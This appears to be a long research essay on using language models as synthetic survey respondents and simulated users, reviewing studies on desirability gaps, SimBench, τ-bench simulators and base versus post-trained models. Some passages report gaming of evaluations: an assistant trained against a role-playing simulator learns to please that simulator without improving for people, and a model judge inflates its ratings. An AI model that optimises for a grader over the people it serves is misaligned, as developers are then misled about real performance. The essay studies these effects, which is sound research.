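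The promise of no judgement backfired with GPT-4.1-mini, nearly doubling its gap on health insurance from 0.20 to 0.38. Chapala and colleagues suggest that mentioning honesty and judgement may make a model treat the prompt more like a test, which would fit the personality results, but they didn't check this. Reversing questions failed because the two versions weren't true opposites. The original question on gender roles was about families in which the man works and the woman looks after the home, and the "reversed" one was about couples who share both, so someone can sensibly say that neither arrangement makes any difference.

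Most of the average effects did not generalise beyond the questions studied. With thousands of synthetic respondents, even a small change on one question is statistically significant, but that doesn't show whether the effect would hold on other questions. To estimate that, the researchers treated each question as a single observation, which left only nine observations and wide intervals. The effects were also inconsistent on other surveys. With GPT-4.1-mini, the full rewording reduced both the divergence and the gap on four of eight questions in the 2024 ANES, and on only two of ten questions from the World Values Survey in all three countries tested, the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain.

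It is also unclear why third-person framing helps. It may make the prompt look less like a test, or stop the model from trying to agree with the user. It may also lead the model to predict a person's answer instead of playing that person. The last explanation fits the finding by Grief-Albert and colleagues that post-trained models are much more accurate when they state survey percentages than when they answer as respondents. All three explanations predict the same improvement, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

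### Approved, left-wing or just common

On all nine questions, the desirable answer was also the one that liberals gave more often, so a model that leaned left would have a positive gap even if approval played no role. Chapala and colleagues acknowledge this, and their data allow a rough check. If a left lean caused the gaps, they should be largest on the questions that most divide liberals and conservatives, but they aren't. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gap is 0.05 on gun regulation, which is very divisive, and 0.30 on opioid addiction, which is not.

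The two least political questions should be the best tests of desirability, but they give different results. On whether the government should do more about opioids, all three models have a gap of about 0.30. On gender roles, the gaps are 0.24, 0.05 and −0.05. The problem with the gender question may be which answer the annotators labelled desirable. It asks whether it is better or worse for the family if the man works and the woman stays at home, and they chose "worse". Only 8% of liberals and 3% of conservatives gave that answer. Most real people said it makes no difference, and when 96% of GPT-3.5's respondents said the same, Sun and colleagues treated it as the harmless answer.

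A third explanation, which involves neither politics nor approval, is that the model leans too heavily on the majority's answer. Suppose a program always gives the most common answer among real people. About 70% of them want the government to do more about opioids, so the program's gap on that question is 0.30. Its gap would also be about 0.30 on same-sex marriage, and about 0.45 on both refugees and racial diversity, because the desirable answer is the most common one on each of these questions. On gender roles it would be about −0.05. GPT-4.1-mini's gaps on the five questions, in the same order, are 0.30, 0.15, 0.29, 0.43 and −0.05. None is further from zero than the program's, so leaning too heavily on the majority's answer could produce all five.

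Llama 3.1 8B's gap of 0.24 on gender roles can't come from giving the most common answer. A World Values Survey question about having a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections is harder to interpret. The share of GPT-4.1-mini's synthetic Dutch respondents who called this "very bad" was 60 points higher than the share of real ones, so at most 40% of real Dutch respondents can have given that answer. People on the left and right differ only modestly on this question, which makes a political lean a less likely explanation. But "very bad" may still have been the most common of the four possible answers, so the model could have been exaggerating the most common view instead of choosing a respectable one.

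Party stereotypes complicate the picture further. The table compares Sun and colleagues' synthetic respondents with real ones on same-sex marriage.

| Respondents | Marriage | Civil unions only | No legal recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Democrats | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Synthetic Democrats | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Real Republicans | 51% | 28% | 21% |
| Synthetic Republicans | 40% | 57% | 4% |

The difference between the parties grew from 35 points to 60. Synthetic Republicans were less likely than real ones to support marriage, which neither a left-wing bias nor a bias toward approved answers would predict. But they also almost never chose the harshest option, which does look like a bias against answers that draw disapproval. Chapala and colleagues' measure counts only the most desirable answer on questions like this, so it would give these Republicans a negative gap and would not reflect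 their shift away from the harshest option.

### A wrong average and too little variety

Synthetic answers can have the wrong average or vary too little, and a researcher needs to know which problem is present. The question about the economy shows that answers can vary too little even when none is more respectable than another. Among real independents, 39% called the economy neither good nor bad, 45% called it bad or very bad, and 16% called it good or very good. Among GPT-3.5's synthetic independents, 93% said neither good nor bad. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.4 for the real independents and 3.0 for the synthetic ones, but the standard deviation fell from 0.95 to 0.27.

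An example about television viewing makes the two problems easier to tell apart. Suppose real people's daily viewing follows a bell curve with a mean of 2.6 hours and a standard deviation of 1 hour. About 8% of them then watch more than four hours a day. The table compares these people with two invented silicon samples.

| Sample | Average | Standard deviation | Share above four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
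| Real people | 2.6 | 1 | 8% |
| Idealised | 2.1 | 1 | 3% |
| Too uniform | 2.6 | 0.25 | Practically none |

A researcher who used the idealised sample would underestimate how much people watch. But a small survey of real people would reveal the half-hour error, and adding half an hour to every answer would correct it. Comparisons between groups would still be accurate if the error were the same in each group.

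The uniform sample would pass a check of its average but would still mislead people who used it. A doctor looking for heavy viewers would conclude that there are none. Someone planning a real experiment would recruit too few people, because the number needed depends on how much people vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of an hour at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7 × (σ/δ)² people, where σ is the standard deviation and δ the difference. That is 251 people per group with the standard deviation of real viewers, but only 16 with that of the uniform sample.

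For a yes-or-no question, the average determines how much the answers vary. When 98% of respondents say yes, the answers vary little, whatever the cause. This is one reason the gaps in Chapala and colleagues' study are so hard to interpret. Questions with graded answers, such as a number of hours or a rating on a long scale, would be more informative.

Differences between groups can also disappear. Chapala and colleagues checked whether each synthetic group resembled its real counterpart more than it resembled the other real groups. With GPT-4.1-mini, this was clearly true only for groups defined by ideology or party. The model's answers barely reflected the real differences between men and women or between age groups, and didn't measurably reflect those between racial groups. Real men and women differed little on these questions, but real racial and age groups differed more. A pollster using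 this sample to study how Black and white Americans differ would mostly measure the model's failure to distinguish them.

### Where simulation works best

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested silicon sampling much more broadly. They combined 20 datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries, and had 45 models predict how a group's answers would divide among the options. A model scores 100 for a perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than giving every option the same probability:

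S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into another, and U is the even split. Take the marriage question again, with real shares of 70%, 18% and 12%. An even split is 37 points away. A prediction of 98%, 2% and 0% is 28 points away, so it scores about 24 even though it nearly eliminates disagreement. (In the actual benchmark, the lower part of the fraction is an average over each dataset.)

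The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most of the others scored below 20, and ten did worse than a simple even split among the answers. Larger models generally did better, so the strongest models of 2026 would probably score higher. More reasoning didn't help, and Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.5, when it reasoned before answering.

Models were best at predicting opinions and self-descriptions in standard surveys. They were worse at predicting choices, such as which gamble people take or whom they would save in a moral dilemma. They did worst on scales measuring manipulativeness and belief in conspiracy theories, where even the top models were often less accurate than assuming an even split across the answers. Hu and colleagues attribute this to post-training that discourages such views. That is plausible, but models did just as badly at predicting how funny people find jokes,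 which doesn't involve disreputable views. Responses on some of these topics may simply be hard to predict.

The effect of post-training depended on how much people agreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement on a scale from 0, where everyone gives the same answer, to 1, where the answers divide evenly. In 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The advantage shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at about 0.8, above which base models did better. The marriage question, at 0.74, is just below that point.

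Some of this pattern comes from the scoring. When people divide almost evenly, a model that has learned nothing and gives every option the same probability is nearly right. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall, so base models could do well on divisive questions just by spreading probability evenly across the options. But a further analysis by Hu and colleagues supports their explanation. They attribute a loss of 1.7 points to the narrower answers of post-trained models and a gain of 6.5 points to other effects, probably better instruction-following.

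Hu and colleagues measured that net gain using the method that suits each kind of model: they had post-trained models state percentages, and read base models' predictions from the probabilities of the next token. A post-trained model that does well on this test may still give nearly identical answers when a pollster has it play 5,441 people one at a time, so the gain does not necessarily contradict the studies in which post-training made models worse at simulating people.

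### Matching a survey without matching behaviour

All of these tests treat the human survey as the truth, but people also slant their answers toward what is approved. Some people who didn't vote tell interviewers that they did. If 60% of a sample voted and a quarter of the others claim they did, the survey will show 70% turnout. A silicon sample that also shows 70% matches the survey perfectly but overstates actual turnout by ten percentage points.

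The error in a prediction of behaviour therefore has two parts:

synthetic − behaviour = (synthetic − survey) + (survey − behaviour)

The desirability gap measures only the first part. If the silicon sample reported 80% turnout, its gap would be 0.10 but its real error would be 0.20. If it reported 60%, it would be correct, yet its gap of −0.10 would make it look biased. A prompt that moved the answer from 60% to 70% would count as an improvement even though it made the answer less accurate.

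None of these studies compares synthetic answers with a record of what people did. Argyle and colleagues compared GPT-3's votes with the votes people reported, and the phrase "I voted for" presupposes that the person voted. The choices in SimBench are mostly hypothetical. The repeated games in which post-trained models predicted people's moves badly are closer to real conduct, but few everyday decisions resemble them.

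Researchers could run such a comparison with existing methods. Electricity meters record what households use, time diaries approximate how long people watch television, and official US records show whether a registered person voted, though not for whom. Researchers could ask a silicon sample about all three. No such record exists for opinions on marriage or refugees. If real respondents made themselves sound more tolerant than they are, a silicon sample that matches their answers will be wrong by the same amount.

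## Simulated users who behave better than real ones

Unlike a synthetic respondent, which answers a single question, a user simulator has to keep up a whole conversation, perhaps as a customer returning an air purifier or a student who wants help with an essay. Developers use simulators in place of real users when they test or train an assistant. Most studies comparing the two find that simulated users are politer, give more information and cause less trouble than real ones. This is consistent with the idealising error, but the simulators are usually assistants playing a part, and they may just go on sounding like assistants.

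### Writing the user's messages and rating the assistant

A simulator can write the user's side of a conversation and rate the assistant afterwards. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulator only writes the user's messages, based on an instruction such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has tools for looking up and changing bookings, and a company policy to follow. At the end, a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state and gave the customer the information they asked for.

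In training, the simulator and the assistant hold thousands of conversations. Either the model that plays the user or a separate judge rates them, and the ratings guide reinforcement learning. The simulator's messages determine which situations the assistant practises on, so if every simulated user is patient and clear, the assistant gets no practice with people who aren't. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated training environments, describes attempts to fix this with simulated users who are vague or emotional, or who have a lasting personality.

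### 451 people in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the simulator's place on 165 τ-bench tasks about flights and online shopping. Participants read the instruction for a task and played the customer it described in a chat with the agent, GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people covered all the tasks. The researchers also ran 31 language models as simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

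To measure how closely each simulator resembled people, they created the User-Sim Index (USI), which is the average of six scores out of 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 cover communication style, how the user gives information, doubt and questions, and reactions to errors. Each combines several measures, such as the share of messages containing words like "please", "thanks" or "sorry". If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

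100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × (2 × 15.3)/(49.0 + 15.3), or 48. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users across groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

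The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared them with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, lower than the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 61.8.

The index shows how far a simulator is from people but not in which direction. A rude simulator that was polite in only 4.8% of its messages would get the same score of 48 as GPT-4o. So a low USI doesn't mean simulated users are too well behaved, and the separate measures are more useful for checking whether they are.

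### Manners, information and doubt

Simulated and real users differ most clearly in politeness. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people doing τ-bench shopping tasks. They found polite expressions in 39.2% of the simulated customers' messages and 19.9% of the people's. The simulated customers also asked questions about twice as often.

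Real customers can be very brief. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. When the agent asked one participant for a name and ZIP code to return an air purifier, the participant typed only those. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number and finished by thanking the agent. The participant needed eight messages, compared with GPT-4o's three.

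Simulators often give more information at once, too. According to *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing a person searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, while real searchers wrote 12.8. *TRACER* (2026), which examines why simulated customers don't pass as human, reports information overload in 78% to 87% of cases for Gemini and Doubao models. But Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated and real customers wrote about the same number of words per message.

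Expressions of uncertainty vary even more between models. They appeared in 14.6% of GPT-4o's messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, but in only 3.0% of messages from another simulator, UserLM-8B. Some of GPT-4o's were theatrical, such as "maybe I'm cursed with bad luck today!" after the agent failed to find an account.

When the agent pulled up the wrong reservation, one participant replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised and asked for help finding the right one. GPT-4o suggested a different approach in 19.1% of its messages, and people did so in 8.4%. These figures come from matching words in all messages, including those that didn't follow an error. Not every simulator differs from people in this way. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini suggested a different approach less often than people did (8% against 12%) and expressed emotion as often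 (1.3%).

Zhou and colleagues used those 50 tasks to test whether a better prompt would help. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, still far above the 11% for people. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotion became rarer. The USI dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. One prompt on 50 tasks doesn't rule out that prompting could work, but it shows that telling a model to be more human can make it exaggerate some behaviors and show less of others.

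### Inflated success rates and ratings

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with human users. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, and completed 77.8% with the most helpful one. Zhou and colleagues say simulators put the agent in "easy mode" by volunteering information and continuing to cooperate when it makes mistakes.

That is plausible, but people also misread instructions. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with real customers and 40.0% of those with simulated ones. Some of the inflated success may therefore come from simulators following the written instructions more exactly, rather than from better manners.

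Tests with simulated users can also understate how well an agent does with real ones. Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States try tasks that their agent, GPT-4o, had already attempted five times with a simulated customer. On tasks it had failed all five times, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with people. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded in only 39.0%. Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks probably comes from selecting tasks the agent had always failed. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so it would probably have done better in further attempts even with the same simulator. The drop on the easier tasks is harder to explain this way.

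Average success rates also don't show differences between customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers would not learn that it works worse for some real ones.

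The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study also rated the agent, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. On average, GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 18% of the scale for overall performance and by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Training on such ratings could reward an assistant that people find robotic. GPT-5.1 was judging an agent, not predicting what people do, so its high ratings aren't an example of the idealising error. It may have rated the agent as more human because the agent's style was that of a closely related model.

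Relying on τ-bench's automatic check instead has its own problems. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. Some participants were presumably wrong, since a customer may not yet know that the refund went to the wrong card. But the check also doesn't measure whether the agent was slow or irritating.

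### Customers who can walk away

The people in these studies were also playing a role. Someone paid to return an imaginary air purifier has no real purifier to be annoyed about and can't decide halfway through to keep it.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, where parents look for partners for their children. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment. For a sample of 374 conversations, a simulator read up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

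Simulated messages were on average 0.09 points closer to a purchase than real ones for customers who eventually paid, and 0.40 points closer for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, and simulated ones in 13.5%. The simulator made customers who were about to leave ask about the price instead, though it didn't invent purchases.

Even a perfect simulator would show a difference like the one between 0.40 and 0.09, which Chen treats as the main evidence that simulators can't represent people losing interest. This is because the simulator has no information about how the conversation will end. Suppose that at some point half of all customers resist (0) and later leave, while the other half consider buying (3) and later pay. A perfect simulator would score 0 half the time and 3 half the time, for an average of 1.5. That average would look 1.5 points too high for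 the customers who left and 1.5 points too low for those who paid.

The better evidence is that the simulator was too keen when simulating both buyers and non-buyers, whereas a perfect simulator's errors would cancel out. Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or perfunctory. The overall error shrank to about a fifth, while the difference between buyers and non-buyers barely changed. Chen concludes that prompting doesn't solve the problem, but it seems more likely that the prompt solved a good part of it and that even a perfect simulator would show much of the remaining difference.

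With the original prompt, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer after a sales pitch, compared with 45% of real ones. That gap is large enough to mislead a developer, because an agent trained on the simulated customers would learn that pitching works much better than it does.

### Training against a simulated user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged simulators by the assistants they help to produce. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a larger Qwen model prompted to role-play a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

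Each simulator received a short description of what the user wanted, such as making a text more concise, and talked to the assistant for up to five turns. The assistant couldn't see the description, so it had to work out the user's goal from the messages. Two other models, which could see the description, scored the conversation.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with help from two of the assistants. At every turn, participants saw both replies side by side without knowing which assistant wrote which, chose one, and continued the conversation from that reply. The assistant trained against the role-playing model won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of those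 with the assistant trained against the role-playing model.

Suh and colleagues tested more simulators on WildBench, which contains 1,024 real conversations and uses language models to check each reply against a list of requirements. The table gives each trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one.

| Simulator used in training | WildBench | People |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
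| Role-playing model, real first message | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-playing model with personas | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Persona prompts, such as one telling the simulator to be impatient, helped but didn't close the gap. Replacing the role-playing model with newer, bigger ones didn't significantly change the assistant's win rate, which was 61.3% with the original model, 60.0% with a 14-billion-parameter model and 63.3% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Making the fine-tuned simulator bigger raised the win rate from 67.9% with 7 billion parameters to 68.4% with 14 billion and 75.0% with 32 billion.

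WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator, because its conversations come from WildChat, as does the simulator's training data. The study with people is fairer in this respect, though it covered only writing tasks, and the simulator's advantage there was smaller but still clear. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator brought the largest gains in creative writing and no significant gain over role-play in maths or coding.

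Training with a role-playing simulator seems to have taught the assistant to please one kind of user. When Suh and colleagues tested it with that simulator, it scored 88.5 out of 100, almost the same as an assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator (88.7). When they tested both with the fine-tuned simulator, the role-play-trained assistant scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. A developer who tested the first assistant only with the simulator used to train it would have seen a large improvement that people didn't notice.

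The experiment doesn't show that excessive politeness made role-play poor for training assistants. Real messages also differ from role-played ones in topic, spelling, vagueness and the order in which people mention things. Just giving the role-playing model a real first message raised the WildBench win rate by 4.5 points. To isolate the effect of politeness, researchers could delete the pleasantries from a role-playing simulator's messages, leave everything else unchanged and train another assistant.

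### Models trained to write as users

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, had already built a simulator much like the fine-tuned one. They trained a Llama base model on 343,951 WildChat conversations to predict the user's next message, given a general description of the user's goal. The model, UserLM-8B, also learned to produce a marker when the user would have left the conversation. A base model was a better starting point than a post-trained one, and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* argues that using a base model would avoid many of the faults that developers now try to fix with prompts.

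Assistants prompted to act as users rarely ended a conversation when the real user had. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and false endings, they scored between 1 and 15, while UserLM-8B scored 64. Assistants also slipped out of the role. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and its conversation partner said it didn't know and asked the simulated user for the answer. GPT-4o kept acting as if it didn't know the answer only 39% of the time, compared with 94% for UserLM-8B.

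As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and programming problems when GPT-4o also simulated the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. They may be right, but no people worked through the same problems with GPT-4o for comparison. UserLM-8B also revealed less of the necessary information and often added demands, such as forbidding certain built-in functions, so some of the drop may come from harder or incomplete problems.

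*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, reacted to replies and gave background, but left out the topic. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how real and simulated users were spread across them. The divergence between two sets of real users was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The lowest divergence between any simulator and real users was 0.246 for coding and 0.411 for writing.

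The clusters show that Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the closest models to real users on coding, asked for alternatives and rejected proposed solutions about as often as people did. But it rarely reproduced terse, businesslike users who just give orders, and it produced too many greetings, thanks and compliments. Part of this difference could come from the assistants, because the real users were talking to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a newer Qwen model. People might also give more thanks for better answers.

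Most simulators were more like each other than like people. Even so, choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation lowered the divergence from 0.246 to 0.226, so the two models can't have identical faults.

Several simulators appear in both this study and the one that introduced the User-Sim Index, and the two rank them differently.

| Simulator | User-Sim Index (higher is closer to people) | Divergence, coding (lower is closer) | Divergence, writing (lower is closer) |
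|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | 0.343 | 0.537 |
| UserLM-8B | 62.0 | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 0.247 | 0.531 |

HumanLM-opinion, another model trained to simulate people, has the lowest index of the 31 simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study, yet it nearly ties for first place on coding. The index uses customer-service tasks with detailed instructions, which small specialised models follow badly. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. It did best on writing, but its training on WildChat gave it an advantage there.

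The poor index scores of specialised simulators don't contradict Suh and colleagues' results. Their fine-tuned simulator was a different, larger model, and they judged it by how much people liked the assistant it helped to train. Nobody has calculated its User-Sim Index, and Zhou and colleagues didn't train assistants. A simulator that muddles order numbers could still be good for training an assistant to help people write blog posts.

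### A belief about good users or an assistant's habit

A simulator could be too polite because the model predicts that users behave as people think they should, which would be the idealising error. Or the model could have learned that customers type "wrong reservation" but still write like an assistant because post-training rewarded that style. The messages would look the same in both cases.

Some of the evidence points to habit rather than idealization. When GPT-5-mini played a customer, it used a long dash in 59% of its messages, compared with 1.7% for people, and using dashes doesn't make someone a better customer. Answering their own questions and failing to end a conversation don't make users better either, but one would expect both from a model trained to keep helping.

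Newer simulators can also be less agreeable than real users. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had models write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. In a smaller sample, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges, about twice as often as people did. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back less than people.

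How often GPT-6 Luna pushed back when simulating users depended heavily on whether the assistant was right. After the assistant endorsed the user's claim, GPT-6 Luna pushed back 16% of the time when the assistant's position was correct and 58% when it was incorrect, compared with 7% and 12% for real users. But when an assistant wrongly endorses a user's claim, the claim is wrong too, so the simulator was arguing against the person it was playing. In one conversation, the user insisted that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer would never see it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, while GPT-6 Luna, playing that user, explained why it was mistaken.

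Language models did all the labelling in this study, and the one that judged pushback and correctness comes from the same family as GPT-6 Luna, so "incorrect" partly means what models in that family would label incorrect. Still, the simulator's behaviour looks much more like an assistant checking facts than like anyone's idea of a good user. In tests of whether an assistant gives in to pressure, a simulator that objects mainly when the assistant is wrong rarely tests whether the assistant will stick to a correct answer.

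Researchers can separate belief from habit directly by asking the model what users do and comparing its answer with how it plays them. If it answers that 15% of customers' messages contain a polite expression but writes one in 49% of its own, its belief is right but its habit doesn't match. If it answers 49%, its belief about customers is false. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) used this design for a game in which a player decides how much of $10 to entrust to someone else. Three models first predicted how traits such as age, education and openness would affect the amount, and then played the game as 50 people with those traits.

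The models' role-play often didn't match their own predictions. All three correctly predicted which levels of openness would make their characters send more, but were badly wrong about how much difference it would make. For education, even the predicted order was wrong. The study has no human players, so it can't show whether the predictions or the role-play were closer to real behaviour. But it shows that a model's behaviour in a role is poor evidence of what it predicts people will do. This fits the finding by Grief-Albert and colleagues that post-trained models state survey percentages more accurately than they answer as respondents.

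Even if the model falsely believes that customers are polite, it might have learned this from sample dialogues in training manuals rather than from people's approval of politeness. To test whether approval has an effect, researchers could borrow the design of the glubbing experiment. They would give the model two descriptions of an invented online shop, both with the same record of how often customers say "please". In one, the staff appreciate it, and in the other, they find it a waste of time. If the simulated customers are equally polite in both, their politeness probably comes from habit. If they are more polite where the staff appreciate it, approval is affecting how the model plays them.

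## Whether one model can both advise people and stand in for them

An insurer and one of its customers could ask the same chatbot about exercise. The customer asks how much to do each week and wants good advice. The insurer has the chatbot play a thousand customers and wants to know how much they really do. Some researchers think developers need separate models for these two jobs. The argument runs as follows:

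1. An adviser should favour good answers.
2. A stand-in should give the answers people actually give, in the same proportions.
3. Post-training on one reward moves a single distribution of answers.
4. Therefore one model cannot do both jobs well.

The premise about stand-ins is hard to dispute, but the one about advisers is incomplete. Someone deciding how to treat a business partner who has just cheated them needs to know how the partner will probably react. An adviser that expects far more people to cooperate than actually do will give bad advice, even if its values are good. So an adviser needs much of the same knowledge as a stand-in, though it uses that knowledge differently.

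A language model has a different distribution of responses for every prompt, so the premise of a single distribution is not strictly true. The reward formula also applies to each prompt separately. If developers reward cooperative answers to requests for advice and leave requests for predictions alone, the best possible model gives the same predictions as before. In practice, the same network handles all prompts, so training on one kind can affect responses to another. In the earlier example, the full reward raised the predicted share of cooperators from 40% to 83%. If a quarter of that reward carried over to predictions, the share would rise to 52%. The argument therefore depends on how much carries over in real models and whether a user can undo the effect with a better prompt.

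### Switching jobs with a prompt

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt. Examples can remind a model of a task it already knows, such as translation. They can also give it new information that should override its expectations, such as one person's answers to ten survey questions, which it must use to predict that person's answer to the eleventh. A model standing in for someone has to use examples in this second way, an ability the paper calls in-context steerability.

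In tests of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, post-trained versions were significantly less accurate than base versions in 35 of 76 comparisons on tasks that needed steering, and more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, post-training reduced accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons and improved it in 8. Post-trained models can still use examples, but the examples are less effective at overriding the models' existing tendencies.

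Post-training often reduced accuracy only slightly. When Google's Gemma predicted a person's answers to the World Values Survey from that person's other answers, it was right 42.1% of the time before post-training and 40.4% after. But the probability it typically gave to the person's real answer fell from about 22% to less than 2%. The post-trained model was wrong about as often, but much more confident in its wrong answers. That is a serious fault in a stand-in, though it looks more like overconfidence than a bias toward predicting good behavior.

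Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* and found that raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely tokens more often, is a poor remedy for overconfidence. Beyond the few most likely tokens, sensible and senseless ones are mixed together, so a higher temperature produces a lot of nonsense along with the variety. Cutting off the unlikely tokens removes many of the sensible ones too, and these losses multiply over the length of a text. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the sensible continuations at each of 20 points in a text, only 12% of the sensible texts remain possible.

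This result matters more for simulated conversations than for surveys, because a multiple-choice question has no nonsense answers once the researcher considers only the listed options. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also treat all valid answers as equally desirable. That suits brainstorming, but a model standing in for people should give some answers often and others rarely.

As earlier sections described, post-trained models can often predict a group's answers more accurately by stating percentages than by answering as its members. Hu and colleagues found that above about 10 billion parameters, post-trained models that stated percentages generally predicted people's answers better than base models did. Scores on their benchmark also had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. So knowing how people answer doesn't seem to conflict with being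 a capable assistant.

A pollster could therefore have a post-trained model state the percentages and an ordinary program draw each respondent's answer at random in those proportions. To keep one respondent's answers consistent, the model would have to state new percentages after every answer. This method does not work for simulating a customer in a chat, because nobody can list every message the customer might type next.

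### Base models as a mixture of voices

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the fullest case for separate models. Kang argues that simulating users is a different problem from building an assistant. A base model has learned from the writing of a huge number of people, so it behaves as if it were averaging over everyone who might be speaking:

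p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) × p(z | c)

Here u is the next message, c is the conversation so far and z is a possible speaker, with their own beliefs and aims. Kang writes this as an integral. Suppose a shop has refused a refund and, given the conversation so far, there is a 70% chance that the customer is calm and a 30% chance that they are furious. If 10% of calm customers and 60% of furious ones swear, the model should swear 25% of the time. Post-training concentrates the model on one speaker, a helpful assistant, who hardly ever swears. Kang thinks many of the failures that researchers blame on language models in general come from asking an assistant to play a user.

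Kang compared seven pairs of base and post-trained models on five collections of conversations. One of the measures was MAUVE, which is close to 1 when two sets of texts are statistically alike. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and two collections of chatbot conversations, and the post-trained models scored substantially lower. In a travel-planning task where the user has a private list of wishes, post-trained models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per message, while base models expressed 0.9 to 1.2 and people expressed 0.9.

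The base models had less of an advantage in the order of conversational moves, such as making a request and then giving details. The table shows how much the models' sequences of three moves differed from people's, where 0 means no difference.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.330 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.325 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.331 | 0.389 |

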